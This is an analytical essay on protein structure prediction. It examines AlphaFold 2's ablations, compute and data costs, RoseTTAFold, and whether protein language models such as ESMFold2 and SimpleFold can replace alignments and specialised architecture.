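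In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) used OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2, with DeepMind's trained parameters. They tested it on 154 proteins that the full network predicted well, skipping one type of operation in all 48 blocks without retraining.

Skipping the transition layers ruined the predictions. The median fall in TM-score was 0.765 for the pair transition layers and 0.829 for the alignment transition layers. Skipping column attention also made predictions worse for most proteins, especially long ones. Skipping triangle attention usually made little difference, while the effect of skipping the triangle multiplicative update varied widely from protein to protein. Skipping both triangle operations led to poor accuracy. When column attention was the only attention left in the Evoformer, the median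 fall in TM-score was just 0.089.

These figures show what a finished network depends on, not what made it better than its predecessors. Transition layers are a standard part of networks built on attention, and later layers have been trained to use their output. A network trained without them from the start would probably adapt to some extent, as the one trained without IPA did. Still, the results indicate, as the original ablations did, that the two triangle operations partly duplicate each other.

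### Why the losses can't be added up

Jumper and colleagues tested how much AlphaFold 2's accuracy depended on two of its sequence databases. When they repeated the CASP14 predictions without BFD, the mean score fell by 0.4 GDT points. Removing MGnify, a collection of metagenome sequences, instead lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, mostly because the predictions for a few proteins got much worse.

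The two databases overlap, so each can mostly make up for the absence of the other. BFD adds 0.4 points when MGnify is already included, but 6.1 − 0.7 = 5.4 points when it isn't. The same applies to IPA and recycling, and perhaps to other pairs of components that nobody removed together. Because a component's contribution depends on which others are already in place, the ablations can't divide the 30 points into fixed shares.

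None of the ablation experiments replaced the Evoformer with a residual convolutional network like the first AlphaFold's, so the contribution of attention as a whole is unknown. DeepMind had also developed its training procedure for the full design, so a reduced version might have lost less accuracy with a procedure tuned for it.

The accuracy losses still reflect method more than compute or data, because the networks in the main ablations learned from the same known structures. Recycling is a partial exception because it runs the network four times for each prediction. Some of its benefit therefore comes from extra inference compute, although it adds little to the training time.

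*John Jumper* (2025), a summary of one of his talks, reports that Jumper held much the same view, crediting many medium-sized research ideas and no single "magic bullet". He worked on the project and has an interest in that account, but AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper and had built a competing end-to-end system, also thought the design contained enough new ideas for six or seven solid papers. AlQuraishi had expected DeepMind to rely on its hardware to get through heavy calculations, but found that it had carefully limited the computation needed. For example, the network trained mostly on pieces of up to 256 residues, yet it could predict proteins of more than 2,000.

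### RoseTTAFold

Baker's laboratory tried to rebuild the main ideas before DeepMind had published them. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, had only the outline that DeepMind gave at the CASP14 conference. They took five ideas from it:

- raw alignments as input
- attention instead of convolution
- an alignment track and a pair track that repeatedly exchange information
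- an equivariant network to refine the coordinates
- end-to-end training

"Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network", the 2021 paper that introduced RoseTTAFold, compared networks with two and three tracks. The two-track network, which processed the sequence alignment and the distances between residues, did considerably better than trRosetta on the CASP14 targets. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which exchanges information with the other two throughout the network, improved accuracy again. The two-track and three-track versions had identical training sets and similar attention layers, so the second gain is good evidence that the design itself helped. AlphaFold 2 has no third track, but recycling does something similar by feeding the structure from one pass into the earlier layers on the next.

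The three-track system, RoseTTAFold, clearly beat the second-placed CASP14 entry but was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Even its models with a predicted lDDT above 0.8 were on average 2.6 Å from the CASP14 structures, whereas half of all AlphaFold 2 models were within 1.6 Å. RoseTTAFold's CASP14 tests came after the structures were known, but in a blind test on 69 medium and hard CAMEO targets it outperformed all the other servers taking part. Researchers also used its models to solve four sets of X-ray data that earlier attempts had failed to solve. trRosetta's models were not accurate enough for any of the four.

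Baek and colleagues thought hardware might explain part of the remaining accuracy gap between RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2. Limited memory restricted the size of their networks, and they had to train on pieces totalling 260 residues and use only the top 1,000 sequences of an alignment. They also pointed out that DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one GPU for a protein of under 400 residues.

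The difference in prediction time probably mattered little. DeepMind spent much of its prediction time averaging over repeated runs with different samples of the alignment, and Jumper and colleagues later found that dropping the averaging made the network eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Memory and missing details of the method are more plausible causes, since the five ideas do not include FAPE, the masked-alignment task or self-distillation.

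RoseTTAFold also shows that end-to-end training does not guarantee a better result. The version that produced coordinates directly was less accurate than the one that passed predicted distances and orientations to Rosetta. Baek and colleagues attributed the gap to limited memory and the direct version's lack of side chains, and they expected that version to catch up.

Baker's laboratory published RoseTTAFold only about seven months after the CASP14 conference, but that is poor evidence of how soon academic groups would have reached similar accuracy on their own. After reading DeepMind's paper, AlQuraishi estimated that they would have needed at least five or six years. He argued that academic progress should be judged by how much Baker's entries improved between CASP13 and CASP14, before anyone outside DeepMind had seen AlphaFold 2. He attributed much of even that improvement to the example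 of the first AlphaFold.

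## How much compute and data did AlphaFold 2 need?

AlphaFold 2's final training run took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, at most about 1% of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. Renting hardware to repeat the run would cost about $80,000 in 2026, less than a laboratory might spend on determining one protein structure. The known structures used for training cost far more to determine, although later experiments showed that a small, varied sample of them is enough for most of the accuracy. Nobody outside DeepMind can say how much compute went into designs that the team dropped.

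### Counting the operations

Jumper and colleagues give the hardware and the training time but no total in FLOP. They trained the network for about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips and then fine-tuned it for about four more days on longer pieces of protein and larger alignments. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how that research group fills gaps in its database of AI models, converts such details into operations:

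compute = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. A TPU v3 chip has two cores and a peak of about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. DeepMind therefore used 64 chips, and eleven days at 40% utilisation give

64 × (1.23 × 10¹⁴) × 950,400 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

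The number of chips is easy to get wrong. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, which AlQuraishi wrote before the AlphaFold 2 paper came out, mentions "128 TPUs for several weeks". Reading this as 128 chips gives 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP for the same eleven days, twice the correct figure. The Guinness entry lists 16 chips, but these are probably boards of four chips each, and taking the number literally gives a quarter of the correct figure. The "several weeks" may be correct, since self-distillation required DeepMind to train the network twice.

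Epoch AI allows for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction when utilisation is the only assumption. That puts the true figure between about 1 × 10²¹ and 9 × 10²¹, so even the doubled answer is within the margin. The mistake matters more when comparing two systems, because it could double or halve the apparent growth in compute.

A later retraining offers a check on the assumption that the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes a reproduction of AlphaFold 2 trained from scratch on 44 Nvidia A100 GPUs in about 50,000 GPU hours. An A100 has a peak of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same formula gives 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, over seven times the figure for AlphaFold 2. Since the two training jobs were nearly the same, the GPUs almost certainly ran far below 40% of their peak. Many steps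 in the network move a lot of data for little arithmetic, and if this also slowed the TPUs, AlphaFold 2's true count is below 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Either way, the run was small for its time. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts GPT-3 at roughly the scale of a 2023 protein model that took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so GPT-3's training was roughly 100 to 200 times larger than AlphaFold 2's final run. ImageGPT, an image generator that OpenAI also released in 2020, took 8.1 × 10²¹ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, more than twice as many as AlphaFold 2.

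In the published recipe, DeepMind first trained a network for self-distillation, then five more for the final system, each from a different random starting point. If all six had trained for the full eleven days, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, still a small fraction of the compute used to train GPT-3.

### The cost in money

Carlos Outeiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would take about 50,000 A100 hours, or about $80,000 at Amazon's 2026 prices ($1.60 an hour). The number of hours matches OpenFold's, so the estimate is best read as the cost of repeating the final training run today with the method already known.

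It also leaves out the first of the two training runs. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes OpenFold's training data, calls the cost of training the full model from scratch prohibitive, so the team used DeepMind's trained network to generate the self-distillation examples. Including that first run would bring the total cost to about $160,000.

Neither sum includes the cost of making the alignments, which requires searching the sequence databases for every training protein. *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* puts this at millions of CPU hours. At an assumed three cents an hour, every million hours would add $30,000. DeepMind never released its training alignments, so the OpenFold team had to make its own before it could start training.

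### Most of the accuracy came early

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU hours, 3% of the total, and about 95% after 2,500. At Outeiral's price, the first 1,500 hours would cost $2,400.

These percentages understate how useful the remaining training was. The finished network had an lDDT of about 0.90 on the validation proteins, so 90% of its accuracy is about 0.81. The other 97% of the training raised the score from 0.81 to 0.90, which roughly halved the distance from a perfect score. This improvement was valuable because AlphaFold 2 stood out at CASP14 for predicting the details of structures correctly as well as their topology.

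Ahdritz and colleagues also tracked what the network learned during training. After 1,000 training steps, it could predict ten-residue fragments with a GDT_TS above 50, while whole proteins scored below 10. By step 3,000, the fragments scored about 90 and whole proteins about 70. Recognisable helices appeared some time after the overall shape was roughly right, followed by sheets and then rarer features.

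Fine-tuning took four of AlphaFold 2's eleven days of training, but in OpenFold it improved overall scores only modestly, even for proteins of more than 500 residues. It mainly removed chemically impossible details, such as overlapping atoms, and did so early on. A shorter fine-tuning stage would probably have worked almost as well.

Some training runs stalled for thousands of steps at an lDDT of 0.30 to 0.35. The OpenFold team traced this to the cap on large errors in FAPE, the main training objective. DeepMind's procedure applied the cap to whole batches, about nine in ten. Early in training, when nearly every error is large, the network learns very little from a capped batch. The OpenFold team instead capped about nine in ten proteins within every batch. All 15 runs under the new rule learned quickly. Of five runs under the old rule, two were late to get past the plateau and one never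 did. With the change, the network also reached high accuracy about 30% sooner, which saved compute as well as time.

Most later speed-ups shortened training without reducing the compute it used. ScaleFold, a 2024 training system from Nvidia engineers, cut the first stage of training from a week to ten hours using 2,080 H100 GPUs. It used 20,800 GPU hours, compared with about 10,750 chip hours for DeepMind's first stage, and each H100 has about eight times the peak speed of a TPU v3 chip. ScaleFold therefore occupied roughly 15 times as much computing capacity, measured as peak speed multiplied by hours, to finish 17 times sooner. It wasted less GPU time than earlier code, but training still required essentially the same arithmetic.

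### Training on fewer structures

Because the early part of training takes so little compute, Ahdritz and colleagues could repeat it many times with less data. They trained new networks for about 7,000 steps without self-distillation. They trained some on random samples of the known structures. For others, they removed whole kinds of structure using CATH, a classification that groups protein domains by shape and in which domains with the same topology share an overall fold.

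| Training set | Protein chains | lDDT on validation proteins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full set, trained for 20,000 steps | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | over 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| Mainly strands | 21,100 | 0.71 |
| Mainly helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| 10% of topologies | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| 5% of topologies | about 2,000 | 0.57 |

Training on a random 7.6% of the chains worked almost as well at this stage as training on the full set. Variety mattered more than quantity, since 10,000 random chains gave much better results than 21,100 chains made mainly of strands. The networks trained mainly on one kind of structure were still surprisingly good at predicting the other. Both scored above 0.7 on domains that mix helices and strands, although their training sets contained a few examples of the other kind. The network seems to learn mostly from local patterns,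 which recur in proteins with quite different folds.

These runs were short, so they don't show that 10,000 chains could produce a finished AlphaFold 2. The networks had not yet learned the rarer structural features or how to assess a structure's physical plausibility, which the full network learns later.

With 1,000 chains, the smallest sample, OpenFold reached an lDDT of 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP13. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the new architecture was 100 times more data-efficient. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025) similarly reports Jumper saying that AlphaFold 2 beat its predecessor with 1% of the data, and *John Jumper* reports him describing the research as equivalent to a 100-fold amplification of the data.

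The factor of 100 is probably too high. It is based on the first AlphaFold learning from over 100,000 chains, but DeepMind's paper on that system gives 29,427 domains, which would make the factor about 30. The two scores also come from different proteins, since OpenFold was tested on ones from CAMEO and the first AlphaFold on unusually hard ones from CASP. Still, even a tenfold advantage would be large, and it came from changes in method.

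The result is also weak evidence about how many sequences the network needs, because every version of OpenFold still received full alignments. The early coevolution programs had shown that such alignments carry much structural information. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, AlphaFold 2 learns to get from an alignment to a structure, so its ability to learn from few structures may not carry over to problems without a coevolution signal.

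### The Protein Data Bank as an input

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures the PDB had released by 30 April 2018. According to couteiral, the archive held about 140,000 structures that year and holds roughly 240,000 now, growth of about 7% a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by 6.5% from 2022 to 2023, a rate that would double the archive in eleven years. The metagenome database MGnify grew by 20% over the same year.

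Many PDB structures are near-copies of one another, because researchers often solve the same protein with different mutations or bound molecules. OpenFold's training set began with about 640,000 experimental structures, of which only 132,000 were unique. DeepMind handled the remaining near-duplicates by grouping chains that share at least 40% of their sequence and sampling each chain in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A group of 200 similar chains therefore appears in training about as often as one chain with no relatives.

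Solving one protein structure experimentally takes about a year and costs about $100,000, according to Jumper in TBPN Digest. At that price, 132,000 unique structures would cost about $13 billion, more than 100,000 times as much as renting the GPUs for the final training run. Even the random sample of 10,000 chains would cost about $1 billion. The true cost of building the archive may be quite different, since a variant of a known structure is usually much easier to solve than the first one. DeepMind paid none of it, because the PDB is free to use and laboratories had solved the structures for their own research.

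The sequences were also free, but organising them took work. DeepMind's team built its BFD database by clustering 2.4 billion protein sequences by similarity, many of them from soil and ocean samples. It then discarded clusters with fewer than three members and added sequences from another metagenome collection. BFD covers 2.2 billion sequences in about 66 million families. AlphaFold 2 needed both BFD and MGnify to reach its full accuracy at CASP14.

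### Where compute was still a limit

Although the final run cost little, memory was one obstacle that would have prevented some laboratories from doing it in 2019. Triangle attention computes a weight for every combination of three residues, so a 256-residue piece needs 16.8 million weights each time, and doubling the length multiplies that by eight. During training, the program must also store or recompute the intermediate results of every layer to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepMind could fit only one cropped protein on each core, so a batch of 128 proteins took 128 cores.

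A smaller laboratory can imitate a large batch by adding up the results of several smaller ones, as the OpenFold team did on its 44 GPUs, but training takes longer. On eight A100s, the full 50,000 GPU-hours would take about 260 days. Training trRosetta would take less than a week on eight GPUs. The A100 came out only in May 2020, as CASP14 was starting, so an academic group would have had to develop the network on slower hardware.

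AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that his own group had spent two years on networks that handle rotation the way AlphaFold 2's structure module does, and that the networks' heavy computing requirements had slowed the group's progress.

The largest unknown is how much compute DeepMind used on experiments it did not publish. AlQuraishi expected that the team had tried many approaches and that outsiders would hear only about the "distilled and beautified result". OpenFold's training curve gives a rough idea of how much compute such experiments might have needed. If DeepMind had judged each new idea after 1,500 GPU hours, 100 ideas would have taken 150,000 hours, three times as many as the final run. A thousand ideas would have taken 30 times as many hours as the final run and cost $2.4 million at 2026 prices. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the search for a design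 can easily use much more compute than the final training run.

Nazim Bouatta, one of OpenFold's two lead authors, calls supercomputers "the microscope of the modern era for biology and drug discovery" in *AI, computation, and the folds of life* (2024), a University of Texas press release about supercomputers and OpenFold.

Having less compute can also push a researcher towards better methods. In a talk transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, Jumper says he left a job simulating proteins on custom chips and went back to university. He didn't want to do the same work with less computing power, so he turned to statistics and machine learning.

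### Why a company got there first

Soon after CASP14, AlQuraishi ranked the reasons for DeepMind's success. He put the individual team members first, and thought that even a different group at DeepMind would probably have had a different outcome. He considered resources "not to be underestimated", but less important than how DeepMind organised its research.

DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties and had often spent years mastering one discipline. University laboratories depend on students and postdocs who leave after a few years and need their own results to build a career. The abstract for AlphaFold 2's CASP14 entry lists 18 joint first authors. AlQuraishi thinks academic incentives make that kind of cooperation impossible, because universities reward individual effort.

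He also saw a drawback to this "fast and focused" approach. Several laboratories working over ten years would have published many different ideas, some useful for other problems. DeepMind's success made alternative solutions harder to publish, because a second solution to a solved problem attracts less interest.

couteiral describes a shortage of skills as well. He recalls that almost nobody in structural biology used deep learning before 2018. His own supervisor's group at Oxford took it up around that year, and he dates the Baker laboratory's first real deep learning paper, on trRosetta, to 2019. More GPUs would not have helped these groups much until they had people who knew how to use them.

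On this evidence, a well-funded academic group could probably have afforded the final training run, perhaps with time on a public supercomputer. Paying a large team to work full-time on one problem would have been much harder. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, 18 people would have cost about $5.4 million over the year and a half between the CASP13 conference and the start of CASP14. That is nearly 70 times the 2026 price of the final run.

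## Can larger general-purpose models replace alignments and specialised design?

AlphaFold 2 depends on an alignment of each protein's relatives and on a network designed around protein geometry. Researchers have since tried to do without both. They train large general-purpose networks, called protein language models, on millions of separate sequences and predict structures from what the networks have learned. ESMFold2, the leading system of this kind, comes close to AlphaFold 3 on single proteins without using an alignment, but it does better with one and keeps several specialised parts. Apple's SimpleFold has a much plainer design and roughly matches the first ESMFold. However, about 98% of its training structures were predicted by earlier programs.

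### Learning from hidden amino acids

A protein language model learns by filling in blanks. The training program hides some of the amino acids in a sequence, and the network estimates the probability of each possible amino acid at every hidden position. AlphaFold 2 does this as a side task, with a whole alignment to look at. A language model sees one sequence at a time and has no other objective. Yoo, in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of seminar slides on ESMFold2, gives the loss for one sequence as

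L = −Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | visible residues)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions and xᵢ is the correct amino acid at position i. Giving the correct amino acid a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, while guessing evenly among all twenty adds 3.00.

To do much better than guessing, the network has to learn which positions depend on one another. Coevolution programs also use these dependencies, but they fit a new model to each protein family, whereas a language model has one set of parameters for all proteins.

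The network is a transformer, a stack of attention layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights between positions, and some heads give high weights to pairs of residues that touch. Researchers can therefore read contacts from the weights with a simple formula, a logistic regression:

P(i and j touch) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + Σₖ βₖ aᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾)])

Here aᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the attention between the two positions in head k, and the β's set how much each head counts. Yoo reports that the ESMFold2 team fitted the β's on just 20 proteins of known structure and tested them on 20,775. Twenty proteins are far too few to train a program to recognise contacts, so the language model must already have learned most of what this requires from sequences.

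A protein language model learns from sequence databases during training, so it does not have to search them for each new protein as AlphaFold 2 does. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that leaving out the alignment makes ESMFold2 about ten times faster.

Language models probably learn something closer to coevolution than to physics. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) studied a consistent error in which predictions show isoforms (alternative versions of a protein from the same gene) as structured fragments. A piece of a protein may not hold its shape without the rest, so the error suggests that the model recognises familiar motifs without working out whether the whole chain would be stable.

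### ESM-2 and ESMFold

Alex Rives's team, then at Meta, released the language model ESM-2 in 2022. It came in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, according to *Recent advances in deep learning and language models for studying the microbiome*. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* puts the largest version at about 100 times the parameter count of AlphaFold 2.

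Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, write that the ESM-2 models read nearly a trillion amino acids, in about 45 passes through the same 65 million sequences. They estimate training compute as

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of amino acids read. For the largest ESM-2 this gives about 9 × 10²² FLOP, some 30 times AlphaFold 2's final training run. The larger models were better at picking out contacts, but the returns shrank. Cheng and colleagues describe the improvement from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters as marginal.

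ESMFold turns ESM-2's internal representations into a structure. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* describes it as a simplified Evoformer followed by a structure module like AlphaFold 2's. ESMFold was almost as accurate as AlphaFold 2 on ordinary proteins but much less accurate on hard ones. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports average TM-scores of 0.853 for ESMFold and 0.863 for AlphaFold 2 on 183 CAMEO targets, and 0.701 and 0.845 on 70 harder targets from CASP14.

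A likely reason is that CASP favours unusual proteins, which have few relatives in a language model's training data. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, told Scientific American (*New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*) that his team had found the first ESMFold not especially good at unusual structures, particularly in metagenome data. Viral proteins are also scarce in the training data. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that ESM models place them between well-modelled cellular proteins and random sequences. Larger models narrowed the gap, but by amounts that varied across viral families.

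ESM-2's developers did find that language models tend to beat alignment-based programs on orphan proteins, which have few or no close relatives. The two findings are compatible because AlphaFold 2 has almost nothing to align for an orphan, so a program can beat it on these proteins and still be inaccurate.

ESMFold also depended indirectly on alignments. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* reports that ESMFold's training set included around 13 million structures that AlphaFold had predicted using alignments.

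### Do the returns to scale run out?

ESM-2's shrinking returns were probably due more to repeating the same training data than to any limit on what larger models can learn. Cheng and colleagues trained models of 150 million and 3 billion parameters on 200 billion amino acids, repeating a standard set of 45 million sequences about 13 times. The larger masked model overfitted severely: it memorised its training sequences and did worse on new ones. Adding metagenomic sequences, for a total of 939 million sequences and 194 billion amino acids, removed the overfitting and improved the models' performance on proteins unlike any in the training set.

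They went on to train over 300 models, the largest with 10.7 billion parameters, to find the best way of spending a given amount of compute. For masked models they found

N ∝ C^0.776 and D ∝ C^0.230

With ten times the compute, a team should use about six times as many parameters and train on 1.7 times as many amino acids. The tenfold increase lowers the loss by only about 7.5%. To check this split between parameters and data, Cheng and colleagues trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model with the same compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and it did better than ESM-2 on a range of practical tasks.

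Rives's team used more data to train ESM Cambrian (ESMC), the language model behind ESMFold2. Rives is now head of science at Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. ESMC was trained on 2.8 billion sequences, most of them metagenomic. By Yoo's count, that is about 56 times as many as ESM-2. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* compares the ESMC and ESM-2 families by how precisely they predict contacts in CASP15 proteins. The table also gives training compute, with the ESMC figures taken from Biohub's *ESMC* and the ESM-2 figures estimated with the formula above.

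| ESMC model | Training compute (FLOP) | ESM-2 model with similar precision | Its training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million parameters | 1.3 × 10²² | 650 million parameters | about 4 × 10²¹ |
| 600 million parameters | 2.2 × 10²² | 3 billion parameters | about 2 × 10²² |
| 6 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²³ | None (better than all of them) | up to 9 × 10²² |

The small ESMC models take less compute to run than the ESM-2 models they match, but no less to train. Training the 300-million-parameter model took about three times as much compute as training the ESM-2 model it matches. Biohub trained it and the 600-million-parameter model for longer than was efficient, presumably to make them as good as possible for their size. The largest ESMC model was trained with more compute and on much more varied data than any ESM-2 model, so its lead can't be attributed to compute alone.

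Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the preprint, reports that ESMC's contact precision rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² = 0.99). Unlike ESM-2's curve, ESMC's does not flatten, at least up to 6 billion parameters. Biohub calls this "non-diminishing returns to scale", which is true only if increases in compute are measured as multiples. Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, so if going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP adds five points, adding another five requires 10²⁴.

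The two teams also disagree about how large a model should be. Cheng and colleagues' formula gives roughly 85 billion parameters for ESMC's compute budget, whereas Biohub used 6 billion and trained the model on 6.2 trillion amino acids. That budget is more than 200 times the largest one used to fit the formula, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the best split between model size and training data may change with the dataset. They also optimised the loss, while Biohub measured contact prediction. Still, a fourteenfold disagreement suggests that nobody yet has a dependable scaling law for protein structure.

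### What ESMFold2 keeps from AlphaFold

Candido, Hayes and colleagues introduced ESMFold2 in a May 2026 preprint. They left the 6-billion-parameter ESMC unchanged and trained a separate folding network on top of it. ESMFold2 combines the output of all 80 ESMC layers into a pair representation like AlphaFold 2's, and adds information from an alignment if the user supplies one.

*Use ESMFold2 Online*, by Tamarind Bio, a company that hosts the model, describes the rest of the design. The pair representation goes through 48 folding layers, which use AlphaFold 2's triangle multiplicative update but no attention. *Biological Molecules as Language* adds that the program repeats this stage up to six times in training and ten times when predicting, much like recycling in AlphaFold 2. A diffusion network, an idea taken from AlphaFold 3, then starts from randomly placed atoms and gradually moves them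 into position.

ESMFold2 drops triangle attention, but it is far from a plain transformer. Its pair representation, triangle update and repeated passes come from AlphaFold 2.

For complexes, the score is the share of predictions in which the molecules meet in roughly the right way.

| Test | ESMFold2 without an alignment | ESMFold2 with an alignment | AlphaFold 3 with an alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
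| Single proteins (lDDT) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Two proteins | 70% | 76% | 73% |
| Antibody and its target | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| Protein and DNA | 80% | 79% | 82% |

Single-protein prediction is the closest match to what CASP measured for most of its history. An alignment still helps here, closing about a quarter of the remaining gap to a perfect score. With an alignment, ESMFold2 only matches AlphaFold 3, even though training its language model alone took about 80 times as much compute as AlphaFold 2's final training run. For single proteins, the main benefit of that compute is fast prediction without an alignment.

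Folding accuracy improved with the language model's training compute, for both single proteins and pairs. Folding accuracy is better evidence than contact precision that scale helps, because it measures the finished structures.

ESMFold2's advantage on antibodies is plausible but small. Neurohive reports success rates of 50% for ESMFold2 and 47% for AlphaFold 3, each plus or minus two percentage points. More computing at prediction time made a much larger difference. When the team generated 1,000 samples per target and picked the one with the highest confidence score, the success rate rose from 49% to 65%. A version with half as many folding layers also reached 65%.

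In *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, Tamarind Bio repeated the antibody comparison. On the preprint's benchmark, it measured 71.1% for ESMFold2 and quoted a published 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. The ESMFold2 figure is so far above the preprint's that the two tests must have used different settings. A stricter test, limited to structures too recent for the programs to have trained on, gave 65.5% for ESMFold2 and 60.9% for AlphaFold 3. ESMFold2 is therefore probably better at antibodies, but only by a few points.

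### The "bitter lesson" argument

In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. He called this the bitter lesson because researchers keep building their knowledge into programs that general methods later outperform. Latent Space's *ESM*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Rives, argues that the lesson "is coming for proteins".

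The case for replacing alignments is that they reflect a human choice about what information a network should use, and they help only where a protein has useful relatives. Antibodies mutate so quickly that they have no such relatives, and AlphaFold does poorly on them. A model trained on enough different sequences could learn the relationships between proteins, including ones that no alignment would show. It could also keep improving for longer, because sequences are far more plentiful than known structures. Yoo compares this to computer vision, where researchers once designed image features by hand and later let deep networks learn them.

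Biohub (2026) states a stronger version of the underlying hypothesis, that a language model trained on the sequences of all life will learn the rules by which proteins fold, interact and function.

Rives's record gives the argument some weight. His team kept working without alignments after AlphaFold 2's success, when the evidence favoured using them, and ESMC has since closed much of the accuracy gap. But Latent Space goes too far in crediting the result to "vanilla" transformers trained on large and diverse datasets, because that description fits ESMC but not ESMFold2, the model that predicts the structures.

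A footnote to the same introduction adds that the training data included AlphaFold 2 predictions, which makes the system "a distillation of AlphaFold" and indirectly dependent on alignments. The footnote names ESMC, but Biohub lists only sequences in ESMC's training data, so the folding network was presumably the part trained on the predictions.

Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT, whose earlier work extended coevolution methods to metagenomes, told Scientific American that ESMFold2's predictions of interacting proteins were impressive but not very surprising. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, had already announced large gains on the same problem with a proprietary model, and other open models that Biohub had not directly compared with ESMFold2 were also doing well. The open model OpenDDE scored 68.2% in Tamarind Bio's stricter antibody test, ahead of ESMFold2. Steinegger's main question was whether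 ESMFold2 had fixed its predecessor's weakness on proteins very different from known ones. If it has mostly learned to recall familiar motifs, it should still predict those proteins poorly.

The scaling results support a more limited version of the argument. Larger models kept improving only when researchers also gave them new kinds of sequences, so compute was not enough by itself. Sutton's lesson also gives little basis for predicting timing. AlphaFold 2 reached high accuracy in 2020 with a small fraction of the compute that ESMC used.

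### SimpleFold, a plainer test

SimpleFold tests whether the specialised parts are necessary. Wang and colleagues, at Apple, removed the alignment, the pair representation, the triangle updates and the equivariant layers, leaving a stack of standard transformer blocks much like those in image generators. The program learns about rotation only from training structures turned in random directions.

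It places the atoms by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In training, the program mixes a real structure x with random noise ε:

xₜ = t x + (1 − t) ε

At t = 0 the atoms' positions are pure noise (ε), at t = 1 they are correct (x), and in between they are a weighted mixture of the two. The network receives this mixture and the protein's sequence, and learns to predict x − ε, the movement from the noise to the correct positions. For example, if one coordinate of an atom should be 10 and the noise puts it at 2, then at t = 0.25 the network receives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 and should predict a movement of 8. To fold a new protein, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted movements in many small steps.

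Wang and colleagues trained six sizes of their model. All of them take their input from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, whose weights stay fixed. The table gives average TM-scores for four of the sizes and for the two older programs.

| Program | CAMEO targets | CASP14 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 360 million parameters | 0.826 | 0.674 |
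| SimpleFold, 1.6 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.712 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |

The largest SimpleFold model and ESMFold are about equally accurate. SimpleFold has a higher average on CASP14, but their medians are the same (0.792), and ESMFold is slightly ahead on CAMEO. Both models take their input from ESM-2 and were trained on millions of predicted structures, so comparing them is a reasonable test of ESMFold's simplified Evoformer. A plain transformer seems to do about as well when a language model supplies the input.

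Neither program comes near AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 targets. Making SimpleFold 30 times larger closed almost half of the gap, but more than half of that gain came from going from 100 million to 360 million parameters. Going from 360 million to 3 billion added 0.046, and part of that may be due to data, since the largest model trained on about four times as many structures as the others. The smallest model needs more compute than its size suggests, because it can't run without a language model 30 times as large.

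SimpleFold's training data make it a poor test of what a plain transformer could have achieved without AlphaFold 2. The largest model was trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly nine million predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. ESMFold was itself trained on AlphaFold's predictions. Even in the final stage, when Wang and colleagues used only their best data, the training set contained about 270,000 predicted structures and 160,000 experimental ones.

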